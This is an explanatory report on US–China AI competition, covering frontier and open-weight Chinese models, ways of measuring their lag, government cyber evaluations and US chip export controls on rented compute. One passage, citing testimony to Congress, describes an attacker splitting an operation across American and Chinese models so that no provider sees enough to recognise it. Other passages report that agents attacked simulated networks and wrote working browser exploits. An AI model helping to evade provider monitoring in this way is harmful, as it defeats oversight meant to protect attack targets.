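# US–China Competition in AI: Effects on Frontier Agents, Safety and Global Influence

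## The two countries' AI industries and what they compete for

The United States and China have the two most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) industries in the world. Companies in both countries build general-purpose models that write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have both made leadership in AI a national priority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’* (2026). American developers draw on private capital and mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own servers. Chinese developers have less money and fewer advanced chips, in part because of American export controls (rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or technology to certain buyers or places). They publish many of their models for anyone to use. Politicians and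 journalists usually use the word "race" for what are several competitions, and neither country leads in all of them.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, which late in 2026 ranked first among public models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. There is no agreed boundary for the category. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) collects definitions based on relative capability, risk or the amount of computing used in training, and notes that some people dismiss the term as hype. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose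 models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led study with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, also includes specialised models, as well as agents and robots that run on frontier models. A Chinese and an American official who both speak of "frontier AI" may therefore mean different systems.

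An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Given a bug report, a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can search the program's files, edit them, run the tests and try again if the tests fail. Definitions of an agent agree across borders. The World Internet Conference and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both describe a system that plans, acts in several steps and interacts with its surroundings with little human supervision.

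Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run models, whether they own it or rent it. For example, a Chinese startup has compute if it rents American chips in a data centre elsewhere in Asia.

Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training is the large first run that gives the model its general abilities, for instance by having it predict the next word across a vast collection of web pages. Post-training then shapes how the model does particular tasks, for instance by rewarding it when the code it writes passes a test. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. If those estimates are roughly right, the size of a company's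 largest pre-training run has become a poor guide to its position.

A model has open weights when its developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers it learned from data, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Many models in Alibaba's Qwen family have open weights. In Hass, Chan and Edelman (2026), *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, R. David Edelman, a former White House technology official, compared a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to a meal that comes with its recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how much developers share, since, as Edelman pointed out, many publish the weights but not the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that nobody can recall open weights once they are published and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

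Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field, such as a single system that outdoes the best specialists in chemistry, law and military planning. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any mental task a person can. *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*, an article by Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, reports that a September 2026 executive order told US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" in communications without legal force. In those communications, the word may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

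### Companies and government bodies

| Group | Name | Main role in AI |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratories | OpenAI | GPT models and ChatGPT |
| | Anthropic | Claude models; Claude Code |
| | Google DeepMind | Gemini models; the open-weight Gemma series |
| | Meta | Llama, an early standard among open-weight models |
| | xAI | Grok models; founded by Elon Musk |
| Large Chinese firms | Alibaba | Qwen models; cloud services; T-Head chips |
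| | Tencent | Hunyuan models; cloud services |
| | ByteDance | Doubao models; Seedance video generator |
| | Huawei | Ascend AI chips; cloud services |
| | Xiaomi | MiMo models; phones and electric cars |
| Chinese startups | DeepSeek | R1 and the low-cost V series |
| | Moonshot AI | Kimi models |
| | Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | GLM models |
| | MiniMax | Language and video models |
| US government | White House | AI strategy and executive orders |
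| | Commerce Department | Chip export controls; model testing at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| | Treasury and State Departments | Diplomacy with Beijing; a hand in drafting chip rules |
| Chinese government | State Council | National AI plans |
| | Ministry of Commerce | Trade countermeasures |
| | Cyberspace Administration | Rules for AI services offered to the public |

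American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese companies. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his April 2026 testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Edelman suspects that a handful of American companies have more free cash flow than the Chinese state could direct to AI, though he offered this as a guess for others to check.

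Chinese developers differ from one another almost as much. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have profitable businesses to pay for research and are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have neither, and Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* describes them as unprofitable laboratories that must keep releasing models to raise money. They are also small. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, by Qian's figures.

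### Three contests under one name

Someone who says China is winning or losing the AI race may be talking about which country reaches a new capability first, which spreads AI furthest through its own economy, or whose models, chips and rules other countries adopt.

The United States leads in capability. In April 2026, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind, with the American advantage visible in mathematics, coding and long agent tasks. Late in the year, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, although Tom's Hardware cautions that a recent change in the index's method counted somewhat against Chinese models. The gap is narrower on other measures. American laboratories care most about competing on capability, because several of them exist to build AGI and expect building it first to have large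 consequences.

Chinese policymakers put more weight on putting AI to use. Chan calls them "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled": they regard AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to the computer or the internet, and want it in factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices. The national programme for this is AI Plus, and robots are one of its priorities. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree says it made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Some Chinese companies have other aims. Alibaba has made AGI its primary goal and wants 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

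It is harder to name a leader in domestic adoption because there is no single measure of it. Chan expects China to innovate faster in physical AI because it has the largest supply chain for robot parts and the largest manufacturing sector, where working robots collect data that engineers use to improve the next generation. He gives the United States the advantage in software, where businesses already pay for licensed products, and considers Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in autonomous driving. Qian warns that commentators often take a Chinese policy document as proof of an achievement. AI Plus is evidence of what Beijing wants, but it does not show how many factories use AI well.

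Which country leads abroad depends on the measure. Chan reports that Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face, and that developers have built more new models on Chinese foundations than on American ones. Low prices help Chinese models spread. In tests by Artificial Analysis that the Los Angeles Times reported in August 2026, a complex piece of work cost $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5. American companies still earn far more from their models, because most of them charge for access. Governments elsewhere are wary of relying on either country. Edelman heard European officials worry that Washington might cut off services their companies had come to depend on, and also about the security of Chinese technology.

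A country can lead in one of these contests and trail in another. Edelman cites 5G, the mobile network standard, as a precedent. The United States built 5G networks at home but still relied on hardware made elsewhere. In AI, a shortage of chips has even helped Chinese laboratories win users abroad, because it forced them to find ways to run models with less computing power, which led to lower prices.

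The distinction matters for safety policy because people use evidence about one contest in arguments about another. Qian describes how, when someone in Washington proposes that American developers slow down, others reply that the United States is good at the frontier while China is good at something else, such as electricity, talent or open-weight downloads, so a slowdown would give up the only American advantage. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power cannot make up for missing advanced chips. Qian concludes that such advantages would matter little to who leads at the frontier during a slowdown. Her argument is persuasive for frontier capability, but it does not resolve the worry about foreign markets, where a cheaper model that is good enough can win customers without reaching the frontier.

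### Main events since 2022

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- October 2023: the department tightens those controls.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, which, with its V3 model, triggers a worldwide sell-off in technology shares, as Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark* recalls.
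- July 2025: the White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which treats technological leadership as a matter of national security.
- August 2025: China's State Council issues its AI Plus plan.
- October 2025: Washington and Beijing strike a tariff truce, which they later extend to 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- July and August 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max score close to the best American models on several public tests.
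- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington.
- 16 November 2026: the Commerce Department restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in other countries.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year by the count of The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Why agents raise the stakes

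A chatbot gives an answer and a person decides what to do with it, while an agent acts on its own, often for hours or longer, and may finish before anyone looks. Alibaba says that Qwen3.8-Max completed a software project over 16 days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that agents carry heightened risk because they act independently, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does harm. This independence also makes agents commercially valuable, so developers in both countries have reason to extend it.

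Cyber operations are the clearest case. The same report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, says that an agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Chan fears that China might be the first to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, which the company says is exceptionally good at finding such flaws, and might try it on American defences. Edelman sees a possible advantage for defenders, because much software ships with flaws that no expert has had time to look for. The report does not settle whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

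Agents can also do AI research, which might make the contest over capability matter more than the others. A better agent can write and run more experiments in a week, leading to a better model and, in turn, a better agent. If this loop is strong, a lead of a few months could widen by itself, and whoever is behind has cause for alarm. If shortages of chips or data hold the loop back, the follower can keep catching up, and wide use of AI may matter more than being first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that progress will accelerate dramatically in this way before 2030, but also that it will plateau or continue at its recent pace. According to Qian, some advocates of a larger American lead already propose self-improving AI as one way to widen the gap.

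Companies also need chips to run agents after training. An agent calls its model repeatedly over long periods, so serving many customers takes a lot of compute. Chan thinks Chinese chips may become good enough for this work, though they are unlikely to match Nvidia's chip for chip. A chip shortage would slow adoption at home and sales abroad, as well as research.

The risks also extend beyond the country whose company built the model. Developers cannot monitor an agent that runs on downloaded weights. Chan warned Congress that a skilled attacker could split an operation between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough of the requests to recognise what the attacker is doing.

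## Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

Alibaba is the most useful single case for understanding Chinese AI developers because it does nearly every part of the work itself, from designing chips and training models to renting out computing power and selling agents. Alibaba and the startups Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all released models in 2026, several with claims that they matched the best American ones. Independent testers usually put these models some months behind, though the gap depends a good deal on what the testers measure.

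### Alibaba

Alibaba aims to build AGI, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, wants 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, which would need roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. The Straits Times reports that he also promised in September that T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, would release the most powerful AI chips in China. T-Head has filed to sell shares in Hong Kong. It is hard to tell how much the AGI goal changes what Alibaba does, since a large cloud company would want more data centres and cheaper chips even if it only hoped to sell ordinary AI services.

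Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, comes in many sizes and is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. Its models have improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into one score. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from September 2023 scores 112, well below the 126 of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was six months older. A preview of Qwen 3.6 Max from April 2026 scores 150, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

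Alibaba sells access to its models through a cloud service, QwenCloud, and builds its own agents on top of them, including Qoder for programmers and QwenWork for office tasks. In August 2026, users in China could try QwenWork for free while users in the United States needed a subscription, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. In November, Alibaba added Live Delivery, in which an agent builds a rough working version early and revises it as the user comments. Someone who wants a stock-control program, for instance, could notice that it counts boxes instead of items before the agent has spent hours on the wrong design. Alibaba is making the Live Delivery plugin open source.

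The company also advertises much longer stretches of independent work. The Decoder reported in August that Qwen3.8-Max, then the flagship, had reproduced and improved on a research paper's results and run a simulated online shop. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, worked for 48 hours without a break and found a molecule for cooling computer chips, which experiments then confirmed. All of these accounts come from Alibaba.

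### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, after a limited preview that began on 11 November. The model accepts text, images and video, and can take in up to a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* equates this to a large code repository or several days of server logs. Mint reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active for any one token.

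The difference between those two numbers comes from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router scores the experts and picks a few, and the model adds their outputs, weighted by score. It doesn't run the other experts. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. Qwen4-Max therefore needs about 142 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 4.8 trillion, or 34 times as many. The design reduces training compute for the same reason.

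The design does not save memory, because the router may select any expert at any moment and whoever runs the model has to keep all the parameters loaded. At one byte each, 2.4 trillion parameters take up 2.4 terabytes, far more memory than any laptop has. When a Chinese company publishes weights on this scale, the organizations that can use them directly are mostly cloud providers, large businesses and well-funded research groups.

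Other recent Chinese flagships have the same structure. Fortune (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters out of 2.4 trillion and Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion. From one Qwen flagship to the next, Alibaba kept the total the same and cut the active parameters by a quarter. It also cut prices by a quarter, from $2.00 to $1.50 per million input tokens and from $6.00 to $4.50 per million output tokens.

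Alibaba says the average cost of a task on Work360, its internal test of professional work, fell by 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67. In yuan the fall was 58%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). The new model used 35% fewer tokens on the test, which together with the 25% price cut would reduce the cost by about half (0.65 × 0.75 ≈ 0.49). The rest of the saving probably comes from cheaper cached input (text the model has already processed and can reuse), whose price fell from $0.25 to as little as $0.075 per million tokens. Cheaper cached input matters most for agents, which send the growing record of their work back to the model at every step. Much of the saving therefore comes from price cuts, which Alibaba could reverse.

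Qwen4-Max's benchmark results are mixed. Alibaba claims that the model beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at coding. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) compares that claim with the company's own charts. On DeepSWE, a coding test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell between them, and a spread of 1.5 points is too small to rank the four models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Alibaba ran these tests itself, with Qwen4-Max set to think for as long as possible.

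### Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek

Moonshot has improved its Kimi models faster than the frontier has moved. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, according to NIST, its parent agency. On Epoch's index, the Kimi line rose from 141 in September 2025 to 152 with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, a faster rate than the frontier's rise of about 14 points a year. Kimi K3 followed in July and went straight to the top of a coding leaderboard run by the testing company Arena, the first Chinese model to do so, as NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported. Its successor is Kimi K3.1 Pro.

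Moonshot published K3's weights but also charges for access to the model on its own servers, and its licence protects some of this income. According to TechInformed, businesses that sell access to K3 and meet certain criteria must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above set numbers of users or levels of revenue must carry its branding. These conditions do not apply to internal use, so a bank could run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot.

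Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and it has released GLM models since 2021. In January 2026 it became the first large Chinese AI developer to go public, raising money through a Hong Kong listing that valued it at $7 billion, and it now plans to list in Shanghai too, according to NIST's background on the company. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which sets almost no conditions on commercial use. It improved the next version without training a new base model. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote in an August announcement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If that is accurate, a developer that cannot afford frequent large pre-training runs can still release a better model within a couple of months.

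DeepSeek competes mainly on price. Its V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, in five of seven tests that CAISI ran. But in November, users reported limits on how much they could chat, and DeepSeek cited a lack of capacity.

These startups train their models with little compute by American standards. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, to train GPT-5. The ratio is rough because Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scores only two points lower on the ECI. Better training methods and learning from the outputs of American models might each account for part of the difference in compute.

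### Why developers open or close their weights

Open weights remove some of the reasons foreign customers might avoid a Chinese supplier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to their needs, and rely on it to stay the same. A hospital that would never send patient records to a server in Beijing might still be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers.

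Publishing weights also helps a company that is short of chips, because other firms can serve the model to customers it has no capacity for. It also brings startups attention, which helps them raise money. Alibaba has another motive, since programmers who start with a small, free Qwen model may later pay for its flagship model or cloud services.

The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that anyone with enough hardware can sell the same model for less than its developer charges, without having paid for the research. AISI points out that the developer also can't ban an attacker from using it. Both problems get worse as models improve, because a better model is more useful to competitors and criminals. Moonshot's licence addresses the commercial problem but can do little to stop criminals.

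Alibaba has alternated between closed and open releases of its largest Qwen models. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. In August 2026, it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max a week after launch, which Quartz (2026) described as its first open release at that scale. Three months later, it kept Qwen4-Max closed. This was closer to a return to Alibaba's practice of a year earlier, though news reports presented it as a break with earlier Qwen flagships.

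In its press release for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba did not explain why it kept the model closed and promised only that smaller open models would follow soon, so its reasons must be inferred. One likely reason is money, because Alibaba's cloud business gains when customers can get the best Qwen model nowhere else. Security may be another, since Alibaba tightened the model's safeguards after a series of incidents had raised concern about open-weight models and cyberattacks. Google already takes the same approach, keeping its flagship Gemini models closed and offering smaller open models under the Gemma name.

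### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time between one group reaching a level of capability and another group matching it. It is hard to measure exactly because developers release models weeks or months apart, and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 describes three ways of handling this. An analyst can match the follower's model to the nearest leading model above it, which makes the lag look too short, or to the nearest one below it, which makes the lag look too long. The third method, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit a smooth line to each group and measure the distance between the lines.

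The estimated lag can change by months depending on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was five months behind measured from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight months behind measured from GPT-5. Linear interpolation between the two American models gives a lag of about seven months.

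For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It averaged the gaps between the two dates and found that open models were four months behind. To test whether a lead was significant, it recalculated the index many times, each time with a random resample of the benchmark results. Epoch counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

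This test is lenient. An open model that loses 94 out of 100 comparisons still passes, and noisier benchmark data makes passing easier. When Epoch required the open model's central score to exceed the closed model's, the average lag grew to six months.

The estimated lag depends on how strict the test is. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a four-month lag corresponds to about 5 points. But the average gap Epoch measured on any given day was 8 points, with a range of 7 to 11, and 8 points equals almost seven months of progress. The stricter lag of six months corresponds to 7 points, which is closer to the measured gap. On this data, six or seven months is a better estimate than four of how long Chinese developers would need to reach a level that an American model has clearly reached.

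Epoch gives two reasons why its measurement may understate the real gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. Leading American laboratories also hold back some of their most capable models, so outsiders cannot test them and the measurement leaves them out. The analysis ended before Moonshot released Kimi K3, so it does not show whether that model narrowed the gap.

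Comparing open and closed models is also different from comparing Chinese and American ones. The open group includes American models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and excludes Chinese models with closed weights. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that the United States had developed every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If Alibaba and its rivals keep their best models closed, open models could fall further behind the frontier even if Chinese laboratories do not.

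### Tests by the British and American governments

AISI looked only at cyber skills and found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI used two kinds of test. The narrow one has 70 separate problems in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, and a model gets five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

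For the longer test, AISI builds simulated company networks and has the model attack them without help. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a step or loses track of a long plan.

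In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* sets out the scores. One test measured how far a model could get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, and the American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models (NIST, 2026).

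Those scores show a wide gap on a single date, but they do not translate directly into months of lag. Frontier models' cyber skills rose very quickly in spring 2026, so a model could be many points behind without being far behind in time. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, with GLM-5.3 the best of them.

CAISI also tests general ability. In April, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's latest full assessment, in July, found GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall, or about six months behind the frontier. On cyber tasks, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, as AISI had in its own tests.

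CAISI's April findings were controversial because they showed the gap between the countries widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the agency probably has a political agenda and noted that Artificial Analysis's index showed a steady gap over the same period. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, which is a reason for caution. But its agreement with AISI on GLM-5.2 supports its credibility, and it reported a shorter lag in July than in April. Together, its two assessments are weak evidence that China was falling steadily further behind.

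Artificial Analysis's scores usually suggest a shorter lag than CAISI's. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), by an independent analyst, measures each open model's lag behind the first closed model with an equal or higher Artificial Analysis score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, which put it 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, so Qwen3.8-Max's 58 in August cannot be compared directly with Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 late in the year.

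### Why the gaps differ

The same Chinese model can look two months behind or eight months behind.

| Model | Who measured it, and how | American model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | DeepSeek's own report | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| | NIST (CAISI), overall | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis scores | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
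| | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| | NIST (CAISI), overall | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |

The smallest estimates of the gap come from the developers themselves. A developer chooses which benchmarks to publish, how long its model can reason and which rivals to include. It also knows the public tests in advance and can train for the skills they reward. Even without cheating, a team that spends months improving its score on a popular coding benchmark may well build a better coding model, but its score will probably rise more than the model's performance on unfamiliar work. CAISI's tests weakened DeepSeek's claims most in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro did almost as well as the top American models.

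Independent testers can err in the other direction by underestimating open models. They often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a host that compresses a model to save money may weaken it. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

Long agent tasks tend to widen the gap because errors add up. If an attack has 32 steps and a model must succeed at every one, a model that succeeds 99% of the time at each step will finish about 72% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 93% of the time will finish about 10%. Those completion rates are close to what the strongest American models and Kimi K3, respectively, achieved on The Last Ones, so a modest difference in reliability might account for a large difference in results. The calculation is simplified, since some steps in a real attack are much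 harder than others. Chinese models also don't always trail on agent tasks. On Alibaba's charts, Kimi K3.1 beat Claude Opus 5.5 at command-line work.

Price also complicates the comparison. A full run of The Last Ones cost AISI about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model. Repeated attempts help when a model fails at random and the user can easily check whether one has worked, but they help much less when the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

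A model half a year behind the frontier is already good enough for some purposes. In October, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to develop working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks exploited flaws revealed by security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

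## Chip controls and rented computing power

Chinese developers have stayed within about half a year of the frontier while training on far less compute than their American rivals. Since 2022 the United States has tried to limit their compute by controlling exports of advanced chips, especially Nvidia's. The controls left a large gap, because Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia chips could often rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close that gap, and within ten days Reuters reported that the move could delay the next Chinese flagship models.

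### How a chip control slows a developer

Governments can control advanced chips more easily than training methods, which are hard to contain because researchers publish papers and change employers. Chips are physical goods that only a few companies can design or make, so an official can stop a shipment by refusing a licence.

A developer with too few chips has to make its pre-training runs smaller or finish them later. A run's length is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips perform each second. Nvidia's H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a developer gets 40% of that peak in practice, a run the size of GPT-5's, which Epoch speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, would occupy about 21,000 H100s for 90 days. A developer with half as many chips could train for 180 days or use half the compute. It could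 also look for a more efficient method, which Chinese laboratories have been good at finding.

Post-training and research need chips too. In much of post-training, the model attempts each task many times, and every attempt uses compute. Researchers also run many small experiments before committing to a large training run, so with fewer chips they test fewer ideas.

After a model is released, a chip shortage limits how many agents can run at once. A developer with a tenth of the chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay from about mid-2025 that opposes the controls, describes how American officials came to see chips for inference (running a trained model) as the last choke point in hardware, because reasoning systems and agents depend on them. DeepSeek's chat limits in November 2026 are an example of how such a shortage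 affects users.

Chip controls take time to work because the chips already in China keep running. The controls have more effect as Nvidia releases faster chips, since a company that keeps its old ones falls behind a rival that replaces them. By the US government's measure, a B300 is 3.4 times as powerful as an H100.

### From October 2022 to the H200

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. BIS later said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". It rewrote the criteria a year after the original restrictions. Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* (2024) gives the main threshold as a total processing performance (TPP, the bureau's measure of a chip's computing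 power) of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with enough TPP per unit of area.

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to meet the earlier requirements and sell in China. The Trump administration banned its export in April 2025, but on 8 December Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). In January BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP, provided that they also stay under a memory bandwidth limit and the applicant meets certain conditions. The H200, at 15,832 TPP, qualifies for this review. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 at 36,000, do not, so a Chinese company that wanted legal access to them had to look abroad.

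The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last days in office in January 2025, was much broader. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different treatment for three tiers of countries, and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the new rule of November 2026 formally rescinded most of it.

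### Renting Nvidia chips in third countries

Renting computing power works like any other cloud service. For example, a data centre operator in the Malaysian state of Johor imports Nvidia servers. A Chinese developer pays for time on them, sends its code and data over the internet and receives the trained model back, without any chips going to China.

For years BIS treated renting out computing power as lawful. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export. However, BIS had required a licence since 2023 for chip sales to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries, and it repeated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. A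 Chinese company's Singapore office therefore needed a licence to buy a Blackwell server, but apparently not to rent one from a local operator.

Southeast Asia became the centre of this trade. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into lists of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and said ByteDance was also a leading cloud customer of Oracle and Google.

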